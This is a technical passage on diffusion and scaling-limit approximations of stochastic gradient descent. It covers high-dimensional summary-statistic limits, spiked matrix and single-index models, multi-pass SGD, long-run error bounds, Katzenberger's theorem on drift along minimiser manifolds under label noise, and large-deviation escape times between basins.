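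−∇u_i·∇L + (η/2) trace(Σ∇²u_i) → h_i(u)

η ∇u_iᵀ Σ ∇u_j → C_ij(u).

The function h is the effective drift and C the effective volatility. If h and the square root of C are locally Lipschitz and the starting values u(x_0) converge in law, then the path of u(x_k) converges weakly to the solution of

du = h(u) dt + C(u)^{1/2} dB,

where B is a standard Brownian motion in k dimensions. The proof bounds the fourth moment of each movement to obtain tightness, then identifies the limit by the generator method.

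### Where the correction comes from

A second-order Taylor expansion of one SGD step gives the drift:

u(x_{k+1}) ≈ u(x_k) − η∇u·(∇L + ξ) + (η²/2)(∇L + ξ)ᵀ∇²u(∇L + ξ).

ξ has mean zero and covariance Σ. Dividing the conditional mean by η gives the expected change per unit of training time.

| Term | Size under localisability | Role in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| −∇u·∇L | order 1 in typical cases | the drift under gradient flow |
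| (η/2)∇Lᵀ∇²u∇L | at most order √η | vanishes |
| (η/2) trace(Σ∇²u) | order 1 at the critical scaling | the correction |
| Third-order remainder | at most order √η | vanishes |

The second and third terms each have a factor of η, but the trace sums noise over d directions. For the squared length, ∇²u is twice the identity, so the correction is η trace(Σ). In the pure-noise example, the correction equals ηd = c and accounts for all the growth. Ben Arous and colleagues write δ for η and V for Σ, so the correction in their paper is (δ/2)⟨V, ∇²u⟩.

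If the first and third terms converge separately at some scaling of η, then at any much smaller scaling the first term has the same limit, but the correction and the volatility vanish, so the statistics evolve as they would under gradient flow. A given set of statistics therefore has at most one critical scaling at which the noise changes the limit. In the examples below, that scaling is η = c/d.

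The standard SDE still works at the critical scaling, where gradient flow fails. By Itô's formula, a statistic u of the SDE's solution has exactly the drift −∇u·∇L + (η/2) trace(Σ∇²u) and the volatility η∇uᵀΣ∇u. This is a reason to prefer the SDE to gradient flow, and the order-1 approximation theorem could not provide it because it treats the dimension d as a constant.

### Spiked matrix estimation

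Suppose each example is a d × d matrix Y = λvvᵀ + W, where v is an unknown unit vector, λ is the signal strength and W has independent standard normal entries. SGD tries to recover v by minimising the squared distance between Y and xxᵀ. Two statistics are enough: the correlation m = x·v, and the squared length ρ of the part of x perpendicular to v. Up to a constant, the average loss is

L = −2λm² + (m² + ρ)².

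Its gradient is −4λmv + 4(m² + ρ)x. The gradient of m is v, and the gradient of ρ is 2(x − mv). Under gradient flow, m therefore changes at rate 4m(λ − m² − ρ) and ρ at rate −8(m² + ρ)ρ.

The gradient noise is −2(W + Wᵀ)x, with covariance Σ = 8(m² + ρ)I + 8xxᵀ. Since m is linear, it has no correction. The second derivative of ρ is 2(I − vvᵀ), so its correction is

η[8(m² + ρ)(d − 1) + 8ρ] → 8c(m² + ρ).

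The volatility of both statistics is of order η and vanishes. The limit is therefore a pair of ordinary differential equations:

dm/dt = 4m(λ − m² − ρ)

dρ/dt = −8(m² + ρ)(ρ − c).

Under gradient flow, where c = 0, ρ falls to zero and m approaches √λ or −√λ for any positive signal, unless m starts at zero. At the critical scaling, ρ tends to c, and m decays to zero if λ is below c but approaches ±√(λ − c) if λ is above c. When λ is above c, the squared cosine of the angle between x and v approaches 1 − c/λ. With λ = 1.2, this limit is 0.17 for c = 1 and 0.92 for c = 0.1.

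For c = 1, Ben Arous and colleagues relate the threshold λ = 1 to a known transition in principal component analysis. However, the threshold changes with c, so it also depends on the learning rate. A user can detect a weaker signal by taking smaller steps, but this requires more examples.

The correction can also keep a run from reaching the good solution even when the run starts out correlated with it. In the version with third-order tensors, with λ = 4, c = 1 and ρ = 1, a run reaches the good solution only if its initial correlation is above about 0.30, and a smaller correlation decays to zero. This barrier disappears as c tends to zero.

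### Close to a fixed point

A random start with coordinates of variance 1/d has a correlation of order 1/√d with v. In the limit m starts at zero, and the differential equation keeps it there. To see whether the run finds the signal, one has to magnify the correlation and follow m̃ = √d m. Its volatility is d times larger and no longer vanishes. For c = 1, once ρ has settled at 1, the limit is

dm̃ = 4(λ − 1)m̃ dt + 2√2 dB.

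This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process if λ is below 1, with a stationary variance of 1/(1 − λ). If λ is above 1, the drift pushes m̃ away from zero, and m̃ takes a training time of about log(d)/(8(λ − 1)) to grow by a factor of √d. For d = 1,500 and λ = 1.2, that is 4.6, or 6,900 steps. The theorem by itself covers only order d steps, but Ben Arous and colleagues expect that joining limits at successive magnifications could prove recovery in order d log d steps.

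Rangriz (2025), in *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks*, studies the same question for a model that outputs f(a·x), where a is a standard normal input. The labels are f(a·x*) plus noise of variance s², for an unknown unit vector x*. Whether SGD can find x* depends on the information exponent of f, which Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath introduced in 2021. It is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which

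α_k = E[f(z)h_k(z)]

is not zero, where z is standard normal and h_k is the k-th Hermite polynomial. The first three are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. The function f(z) = z thus has exponent 1, z² has exponent 2 and z³ − 3z has exponent 3.

The exponent k determines how weak the gradient signal is at a random start. When the correlation m is small, the component of the gradient towards x* is proportional to m^{k−1}. For k = 1 this component is constant, and SGD needs a number of examples proportional to d. For k = 2 it is proportional to m, so m grows exponentially and SGD needs slightly more examples, of order d up to logarithmic factors. For k ≥ 3 it is much smaller, and the number of examples grows like a higher power of d.

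Rangriz derives the limit at the critical scaling for exponents of at least two. With m̃ = √d m, and ρ for the squared length of the part of x perpendicular to x*, the equations have the form

dm̃ = −2(γ(ρ) − α₂ E[f″(√ρ z)]) m̃ dt + noise

dρ/dt = −4ργ(ρ) + 4c n(ρ).

Here γ is the rate at which the gradient shrinks x, excluding the effect of any signal, and n(ρ) > 0 comes from the correction. At a fixed point of the second equation, γ equals cn/ρ, so it is positive. If the information exponent is three or more, α₂ is zero and only γ acts on m̃. The correlation then follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process that keeps reverting to zero. If the exponent is two, the signal term opposes γ, and either can be larger.

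Both outcomes can occur in phase retrieval, where f(z) = z² and the labels do not reveal the sign of a·x*. The drift of m̃ is −12(ρ − 1)m̃. Gradient flow started with m = 0 takes ρ to ⅓, where the drift is 8m̃ and pushes the correlation away from zero. The correction raises ρ, but the drift changes sign only if ρ settles above 1. Rangriz shows that this requires label noise of variance above 4, twice the variance of z², and a learning rate close to the largest stable one. For s² = 10, c must lie between 0.0455 and 0.0475. Above that range ρ grows without bound, although gradient flow keeps it bounded. The zero-correlation point in phase retrieval is therefore repelling in all but extreme cases, which is consistent with the known result that order d log d examples suffice.

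### The limit can depend on the data distribution

Donsker's theorem gives the same Brownian limit for every noise distribution with the same variance. In *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent*, Gheissari and Jagannath (2025) show that a similar result holds for the limits of summary statistics under some conditions. They consider inputs with independent coordinates and enough finite moments, and losses that depend on the data only through a few projections such as a·x, where a is the input and x is a weight or signal vector. If the starting weights and the signal vectors are spread over many coordinates, the limiting differential equations are the same as for Gaussian inputs with the same means and variances, because a·x is a sum of many small independent terms and is nearly Gaussian. If x has a single large coordinate, a·x keeps the distribution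 of the corresponding input coordinate, and they show that the limit for phase retrieval can change.

The SDE near a fixed point can depend on the input distribution, even when the weights are spread out. The central limit approximation for a·x has an error of order 1/√d, which adds a drift of the same order to the correlation. This drift is negligible in the differential equation, but it becomes order one when the correlation is multiplied by √d to obtain the SDE. Gheissari and Jagannath prove that the limit changes for f(z) = h₂(z) + h₃(z) when the inputs have a non-zero third moment. A theory based on Gaussian inputs can therefore be right about the main phase of learning but wrong about how a run leaves a random start.

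### A network with 22 summary statistics

Ben Arous and colleagues also apply their theorem to a classification problem that no linear classifier can solve. The inputs form four Gaussian clusters, centred at μ, −μ, ν and −ν, where μ and ν are perpendicular unit vectors. The clusters at μ and −μ belong to one class, and those at ν and −ν belong to the other. The problem is a noisy version of XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

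The network has four hidden neurons with ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. Its 22 summary statistics are the four output weights, the four correlations of the neurons' input weights with μ, the four with ν, and the ten inner products between the remaining parts of the input weight vectors, including each part with itself. The limit is a differential equation in these 22 variables. Ben Arous and colleagues solve it for small cluster noise by letting this noise tend to zero after the dimension has gone to infinity. If weight decay is not too strong, there are 39 connected sets of fixed points, 24 of which are stable points that classify the data optimally.

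From random Gaussian weights, the run converges to an optimal classifier with probability 3/32, and otherwise to one that generalises poorly. Each neuron comes to respond to one of the four clusters, and the signs of its initial weights determine which. All four are equally likely. The classifier is optimal only if every cluster has a neuron that responds to it, and four neurons cover all four clusters with probability 4!/4⁴ = 3/32. For a cluster without a neuron, the network gives both classes a probability of ½.

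Extra neurons make a missing cluster less likely. The probability of success is 62 percent with 8 neurons, 96 percent with 16 and 99.96 percent with 32. In simulations with 500-dimensional inputs and four neurons, the share of successful runs matched 3/32.

The critical learning rate does not cause the high failure rate. The correction in these equations is proportional to the variance of the cluster noise, so it disappears in the low-noise limit, and gradient flow from the same weights would fail equally often. The poor solutions are unstable, so a run may eventually leave them, but gradient noise does not necessarily make this easy. In a simpler problem with two clusters and two neurons, where half the runs first reach a poor classifier, the limiting noise near that classifier acts in only one direction. This noise vanishes at the boundary that leads to better solutions, and without cluster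 noise the run cannot cross that boundary.

### Several passes over the data

All these results require a fresh example at every step. *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (Fan and Wang, 2026) lets the number of examples n grow in proportion to d and draws each batch at random from the same n examples. In its model, the labels depend on a few projections of the input. At the critical learning rate, the distributions of the coordinates of x and of the predictions on the training examples have limits over any fixed number of epochs. The limit contains a Poisson process instead of Brownian motion.

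The Poisson process counts how often SGD draws a given example. With batches of one, an epoch has n steps, each of which picks the example with probability 1/n. The number of draws per epoch is therefore nearly Poisson with mean 1, and about 37 percent of examples are not drawn in an epoch. Each draw makes the model's output on that example jump by an amount that stays of order one as d grows.

The standard SDE replaces the Poisson count with a normal variable that has the same mean and variance and is negative with probability 0.16. For least squares, this does not change the loss or the other quadratic statistics, because they depend only on the first two moments of the count. For other losses, Fan and Wang find that SGD and the SDE have different limits. In their simulations, SGD could reach local minima that generalised differently from those reached by the SDE or gradient flow.

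The SDE therefore fails here even though its covariance is exact, the variance is finite and every batch is drawn independently. It is accurate when the learning rate is far below the critical scaling, because SGD and the SDE then both follow gradient flow. It is also accurate when n is much larger than d, because few examples repeat and both have the same limit as with fresh data. The linear scaling rule holds in all these regimes as long as the batch size grows more slowly than n, because the limit per epoch depends only on the ratio of learning rate to batch size. This is a second case in which the rule works without a valid Brownian model.

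In *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory*, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026) independently derived the high-dimensional limit of the SDE for repeated data. Their models include two-layer networks. Fan and Wang state that the two sets of equations for the SDE are equivalent.

Reusing data can also make a signal easier to find. When n is proportional to d, the generative exponent replaces the information exponent. It is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which the mean of h_k(z) given the label is not always zero. The function z³ − 3z has information exponent 3, but without label noise its generative exponent is 1, because a label above 2 can come only from an input z above 2, so the mean of h_1(z) = z given that label is not zero.

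### Structured inputs and deeper networks

A short list of statistics is enough when the inputs have equal variance in all directions. In linear regression with input covariance K, the gradient is K(x − x*), so the rate of change of v·x depends on (Kv)·x. The rate of change of (Kv)·x depends on (K²v)·x, and so on. The list stays short if K has only a few distinct eigenvalues. *Exact Dynamics of Multi-class Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) points out that no finite list is enough for classification with a power-law covariance, and tracks the projections onto all these vectors instead.

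*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) keeps the list finite for image-like inputs by assuming that a few directions account for most of the variance. SGD first finds the space these directions span. For phase retrieval with power-law inputs, simulations in *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence* (2025) show that SGD goes through the same phases as gradient flow, with added noise.

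*The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (Dai and Bruna, 2026) extends the method to a network with two hidden layers. The first layer applies one weight vector to every patch of the input, and the second combines the results across patches. The second layer's inputs are neither Gaussian nor fixed, because the first layer is still learning. Dai and Bruna show that they can still use a Gaussian approximation when the weights are spread over many coordinates.

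They follow one correlation per layer, and each correlation drives the other's growth. With steps of order 1/(d log d), slightly below the critical scaling, both correlations reach a constant size after order d log² d examples. Steps of order 1/d then bring both within ε of 1 after order d log(1/ε) more examples. The proof requires an activation function with information exponent 1. In simulations with higher exponents, SGD failed to learn.

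## Runs much longer than the inverse learning rate

The approximation theorems for the standard SDE fix a span T of training time, so they cover T/η steps. With η = 0.01, a run of 100,000 steps has T = 1,000, which makes an error bound that grows exponentially with T useless. Behaviour in such long runs depends on the loss. Near an isolated minimum, the SDE's error can stay small indefinitely. If the minimisers form a curve or a surface, the noise slowly pushes the parameters along it. If the loss has several basins, SGD may eventually cross from one to another.

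### How the error bounds grow

In the proof of weak approximation, the effect of each one-step error depends on how strongly a displacement at that step changes the expected value of the test function at the end of the run. Suppose this sensitivity grows like e^{αs} with the remaining time s. For the order-2 equation, each step contributes an error of order η³e^{αs}, and the total is of order

η²(e^{αT} − 1)/α.

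The actual error can grow with time. In the earlier example of a run that starts on the ridge L(x) = −½x² with η = 0.01, the standard SDE overestimates the variance of SGD by 0.0005 at t = 1 and by 5.9 at t = 5. The error at t = 5 is still only 6 percent of the variance, because the variance has also grown greatly.

*On uniform-in-time diffusion approximation for stochastic gradient descent* (Li and Wang, 2022) extends the span to T = β log(1/η), for some constant β, for general smooth losses. Li and Wang state an error of order η², but their argument gives η^{2−αβ}, which tends to zero if αβ is below 2. SGD typically needs about this long a span to leave a saddle point, so they do not use the SDE to prove an escape time.

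### Bounds that hold for all time

If the loss is strongly convex, the gradient pulls displacements back, and the sensitivity shrinks like e^{−γs}. The total error is then at most of order η²/γ, however long the run. The difficulty is that the noise in the SDE can become stronger far from the minimum, and an SDE path has a nonzero chance of travelling arbitrarily far.

Feng, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Error Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent Algorithms via Diffusion Approximation*, avoid this difficulty by expanding the SDE's expected value of a test function g in powers of η and keeping two terms. The first is the value of g along gradient flow, and the second is η times a correction. They prove that these two terms differ from the mean of g under SGD by at most Cη² at every step, with the same C for all time. The theorem requires the following:

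- Every sample's loss is strongly convex, with the same constant γ, in a ball around the minimum.
- No sample's gradient at the minimum is longer than b, and the radius of the ball exceeds 16b/(3γ). SGD with a small enough learning rate then never leaves a suitable smaller ball in which it starts.
- The sample losses have seven continuous derivatives and g has six.

As time goes to infinity, the correction has a simple limit. In one dimension, let σ² be the noise variance at the minimum x*, and let u₀(x, s) be the value of g after gradient flow has run for time s from x. The stationary mean of g is then

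g(x*) + η(σ²/2) ∫₀^∞ u₀″(x*, s) ds,

up to an error of order η². Taking g to be the squared distance from x* recovers the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck variance, and taking g(x) = x recovers the mean displacement derived earlier for asymmetric losses.

Li and Wang note that this result covers the truncated expansion, not the SDE itself. They modify the order-2 SDE so that its noise fades to zero outside a large ball, and prove that the modified SDE's error stays of order η² for all time. Only the average loss must be strongly convex, not each sample's loss. Each sample's gradient must be bounded on bounded regions, and each gradient step must point inwards far from the origin.

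Ordinary least squares with several parameters and a batch size of one meets neither set of conditions, because one example's loss is flat in every direction perpendicular to its input. If the inputs and labels are bounded, adding weight decay to the loss makes the problem meet both sets.

A loss with two basins can rule out an approximation bound that holds for all time. For example, L(x) = (x² − 1)²/4 has minima at −1 and 1. Suppose the gradient noise is +0.3 or −0.3 with equal probability. Between 0 and 1, the magnitude of the slope reaches 0.385, which exceeds the size of the noise, so with a small learning rate η, SGD started at 1 stays above 0.78 forever. The SDE with the same noise variance eventually crosses to the other basin and, in the long run, spends half its time there. The first crossing takes an extremely long time when η is small, but a bound for all time has to cover it.

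### Minimisers that form a curve or surface

A model with more parameters than training examples usually has many perfect fits. With d parameters and n examples, the perfect fits form a smooth set of dimension d − n, which we call the valley floor, if the gradients of the n predictions are linearly independent at every perfect fit. The loss is curved in directions that leave the floor but constant along the floor, so it is not strongly convex.

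Gradient flow stops when it reaches the floor, but SGD can keep moving along it. Noise along the floor adds up like a random walk, which covers a distance of order η√k in k steps. Noise across the floor produces a systematic movement of order η² per step, as explained below. Both effects reach order one after about η^{−2} steps. After T/η steps, the systematic movement is only of order ηT.

The natural clock for this movement is slow time τ = kη². In slow time, the SGD path satisfies

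x(τ) = x_0 − ∫₀^τ ∇L(x) dA_η − Z_η(τ).

Here A_η(τ) is η times the number of steps so far, or about τ/η, and Z_η(τ) is η times the sum of the gradient noise over those steps. Z_η is the cumulative noise process with η² in place of η, so the martingale theorem can give it a Brownian limit without any magnification, whereas on the ordinary clock the noise in the parameters vanishes. The weight of the gradient term now tends to infinity, which confines the limit to the floor.

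### Katzenberger's theorem

Katzenberger (1991), in *Solutions of a Stochastic Differential Equation Forced onto a Manifold by a Large Drift*, proved a limit theorem for equations of this form. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, applied it to SGD. They write the noise as a matrix σ(x) multiplied by a random vector that does not depend on x, as when SGD draws batches with replacement from a finite data set. The conditions are then as follows:

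- The floor is smooth, the loss has positive curvature in every direction that leaves it, and gradient flow from nearby points converges to it.
- Over any interval of slow time, however short, A_η grows by an amount that tends to infinity, while its individual jumps tend to zero. For SGD, the growth over an interval of length ε is about ε/η and each jump is η.
- The largest jump of the driving noise tends to zero.
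- The quadratic variation of the driving noise, together with the total variation of any drift in it, stays under control as η shrinks. For SGD, the quadratic variation up to τ is at most a constant times τ.

The last two conditions resemble those of the martingale theorem, and Donsker's theorem gives the Brownian limit of the driving noise. Katzenberger concludes that every sequence of learning rates tending to zero has a subsequence along which the paths converge, and that any limit stays on the floor and solves a particular SDE. Li and colleagues show that the whole family converges if that SDE has a solution that exists for all time and stays in the region where gradient flow leads to the floor.

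The initial descent takes on the order of 1/η steps, which is a slow time of order η, so it becomes an instantaneous jump in the limit. The theorem removes this jump by subtracting from the iterates the gradient flow that starts at the same initial point, then adding the point where that flow ends.

To find the limiting SDE, let Φ(x) be the point on the floor where gradient flow from x ends. On the slow clock, the standard SDE has drift −∇L/η and noise coefficient σ. Itô's formula gives

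dΦ(X) = −(1/η) ∂Φ ∇L dτ + ∂Φ σ dW + ½ ∂²Φ[Σ] dτ,

where ∂Φ is the matrix of first derivatives of Φ, and ∂²Φ[Σ] is the sum of its second derivatives weighted by the entries of Σ. The first term would diverge, but it is exactly zero because Φ does not change along gradient flow. Since Φ(x) = x on the floor, the other two terms give the equation for the limit. The matrix ∂Φ projects the noise onto the directions along the floor.

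### Why noise across the floor causes drift along it

Consider a straight valley with loss L(x, y) = ½a(y)x². The floor is the line x = 0, and the curvature a(y) of the walls varies along it. With noise of variance σ², x fluctuates like an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process with variance ησ²/(2a). The slope of the loss along the valley is ½a′(y)x², whose mean is ησ²a′/(4a). Each step moves y by −η times the slope, so over one unit of slow time the drift is

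−σ²a′(y)/(4a(y)).

The parameters move towards the wider part of the valley, although the loss is zero everywhere on the floor. The same displacement x from the floor raises the loss more where the walls are steeper, so a gradient descent step from a displaced point has a component towards flatter walls.

In general, let A be the Hessian and let C solve AC + CA = Σ, with Σ restricted to the directions across the floor. The drift along the floor is −½ tr(C ∂A), where ∂A is the derivative of A along the floor. Li and colleagues derive this term and two others. One keeps the path on a curved floor, and the other appears when the noise across the floor is correlated with the noise along it.

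If the noise has variance 1 in every direction, the drift is −¼ times the derivative of the logarithm of the product of the positive curvatures, and the parameters also diffuse along the floor. (The corollary in the paper has ½ in place of ¼, which does not agree with its general formula or with the straight valley above.)

### Label noise and the trace of the Hessian

The result is simplest for label noise, a random error of +δ or −δ that the training program adds to the label at every step. On the floor the model fits every true label exactly, so the only gradient noise comes from these added errors. For half the squared error, one example's noise is ±δ times the gradient of its prediction. The average outer product of these prediction gradients is also the Hessian, so

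Σ = δ²A.

Then C = (δ²/2)I, and the drift along the floor is −δ²/4 times the gradient of trace(A). The loss has no curvature along the floor, so the noise has no component in those directions. The limit is therefore an ordinary differential equation whose solution lowers the trace of the Hessian, the sum of all the curvatures.

Guy Blanc and co-authors had already shown in 2020 that label noise lowers the trace. Their analysis covered η^{−1.6} steps, over which the total movement is of order η^{0.4} and so vanishes as η → 0. Katzenberger's theorem extends the analysis to η^{−2} steps and to other noise covariances.

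Li and colleagues use the limit to prove that label noise can improve generalisation. In their model, each regression coefficient w_j equals u_j² − v_j², and only κ of the d true coefficients are non-zero. For inputs with entries ±1, the trace of the Hessian is four times the sum of u_j² + v_j². For a given w_j, the smallest possible value of u_j² + v_j² is |w_j|, so lowering the trace favours a small sum of absolute coefficients, and minimising that sum is a standard way to find sparse solutions. SGD with label noise recovers the true coefficients from order κ log d examples, whereas gradient descent without noise, started from very large weights, needs order d. The theorem requires a small enough learning rate and a long enough run, but does not quantify either.

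### A worked example with two parameters

Let the model's prediction be uv and the true label 1, so the loss is (uv − 1)²/2. The minimizers form the hyperbola uv = 1, and we follow the branch where u and v are positive. The trace of the Hessian is u² + v², which on this branch is smallest at u = v = 1.

A step with label noise subtracts ηrv from u and ηru from v, where r is the prediction error measured against the noisy label. Squaring the new values and subtracting shows that D = u² − v² follows

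D_{k+1} = (1 − η²r_k²) D_k

exactly. Near the floor r² is about δ² on average, so D decays like e^{−δ²τ}. The limit theorem gives the same rate. The table shows the limit for a run with δ = 1 that starts at u = 2 and v = ½, with step counts for η = 0.01.

| Steps | Slow time τ | u | v | Trace of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.99 | 0.50 | 4.22 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.38 | 0.72 | 2.43 |
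| 30,000 | 3 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 2.01 |

One unit of ordinary training time, which is 100 steps, changes almost nothing. With label noise of δ = 0.1, the same progress would take 100 times as many steps.

For finite η, uv also fluctuates around 1, which raises the mean of r² to about δ²/(1 − η(u² + v²)/2). At u = v = 1, the decay per step is then η²δ²/(1 − η). At η = 0.01, this is 1 percent faster than the limiting rate. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) derives a rate of the same form for a two-factor model and notes that continuous-time analyses miss the factor 1/(1 − η).

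The example also shows that models equally accurate to order 1 on a fixed time span can behave differently over longer runs. Gradient flow keeps D constant, so it stays at u = 2 and v = ½. The standard SDE, with the label noise covariance, gives dD = −ηδ²D dt and has the correct slow drift. If we replace its noise with noise of equal strength in both directions, D has no drift and moves at random. An error in the noise covariance can therefore change the outcome completely over η^{−2} steps.

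### Does SGD prefer flat minima in general?

The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the covariance of ordinary SGD noise as closely aligned with the Hessian in many networks with more parameters than data, and credits this alignment with moving SGD towards flatter regions. But the effect also depends on the size of the noise. Without label noise, the gradient noise vanishes at a perfect fit, so every term in the limiting equation is zero and the parameters stop moving. Ordinary minibatch noise can therefore move SGD towards flatter regions only before the fit becomes exact.

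*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) argues that SGD tends towards the minima where the batch gradients fluctuate least, which need not be the flattest. Its starting point is that SGD behaves as if it minimised the loss plus η/4 times the mean squared length of the batch gradient. For label noise of equal strength, this penalty is proportional to the trace of the Hessian and gives the same drift as Katzenberger's theorem. If only one of a model's two outputs has noisy labels, however, the penalty lowers the curvature due to that output but allows the curvature due to the other to grow. In experiments on four models, the solutions became sharper as the label noise became more uneven.

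This is a good objection to treating flatness as a general goal of SGD, but the penalty cannot always replace the limit theorem. In the straight valley with constant noise, the penalty is the same everywhere on the floor, so it predicts no drift, whereas the exact limit drifts towards flatter walls.

The choice of optimiser also changes which minima the noise favours. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) derives a slow SDE for Adam. Under label noise, this SDE becomes an ordinary differential equation that lowers a different measure of sharpness than SGD does. *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (2023) uses Katzenberger's theorem to analyse SGD with momentum, and *Flatter, faster* (2022) uses the theorem to find how momentum should scale with the learning rate to speed up the drift. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise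 SGD* (2026) finds that label noise makes the second layer oscillate, which gradually shrinks the weights. This takes the network out of the lazy regime, where its weights barely move and it behaves like a fixed linear model.

### Escapes from one basin to another

Every run moves along a floor after enough steps, but crossing a barrier between basins is a rare event. The functional central limit theorem describes deviations of order √η from gradient flow, while a crossing requires a deviation whose size does not shrink with η. Weak convergence implies that the probability of a crossing within a fixed time tends to zero as η → 0, but not how fast. The exponential rate can be calculated using large-deviation theory.

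Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction. For the parameters to move at velocity v for a short training time h, the average noise over h/η steps must have length |v + ∇L|. The probability of this is roughly

exp(−h|v + ∇L|²/(2ησ²)).

Adding up the exponents along a path gives its total cost, and the cheapest way to climb is to follow gradient flow backwards, with v = ∇L. The loss then rises at rate |∇L|², so climbing a barrier of height ΔL costs 2ΔL/σ². The expected number of steps before an escape is, to leading exponential order,

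exp(2ΔL/(ησ²)).

In the two-basin loss above, the barrier height is ¼. With σ² = 1 and η = 0.01, an escape takes around e^{50}, or 5 × 10²¹, steps, while η^{−2} is 10,000. Because escapes take so much longer, Li and colleagues can treat movement within one basin separately.

For other noise distributions, the cost depends on more than the covariance. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) calculates it from the logarithm of E[exp(−p·g)] for all vectors p, where g is the gradient estimate. This function depends on every moment of the noise. For coin-flip noise of ±1 in the two-basin loss, the cost is 0.538 instead of the Gaussian 0.5, so at η = 0.01 the SDE predicts escapes about 40 times too early. For noise of ±0.3, the cost is infinite because SGD never escapes. Donsker's theorem gives both kinds of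 noise a Brownian limit, but that limit is not reliable for events this rare.

Azizian and colleagues also bound the time to reach the global minimum from above and below by exp(E/η), up to a small error in E. The exponent E depends on the hardest barrier that SGD may have to cross, including barriers it meets after a detour. They tested this on a two-dimensional loss with three minima, starting near the middle one. Some runs first fell into a deeper basin on the side away from the global minimum, and escaping from it accounted for most of the average time. Across 500 runs per learning rate, the logarithm of the time grew in proportion to 1/η, with a slope close to the predicted one.

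The main form of the theorem requires noise with Gaussian-like tails and a positive-definite covariance at every point. With n training examples, sampling noise spans at most n − 1 directions, so its covariance cannot be positive definite for a network with more parameters than examples. Under similar assumptions, *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (2024) finds that SGD eventually concentrates near local minima, approximately following a Boltzmann–Gibbs distribution with temperature η.

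All these estimates assume that the barrier is much higher than ησ²/2. With η = 0.1 and σ² = 1, a barrier of height 0.05 gives an exponent of only 1. Ordinary fluctuations then carry SGD over the barrier, so the exponential formula is inaccurate, as is the assumption that the parameters stay in one basin.
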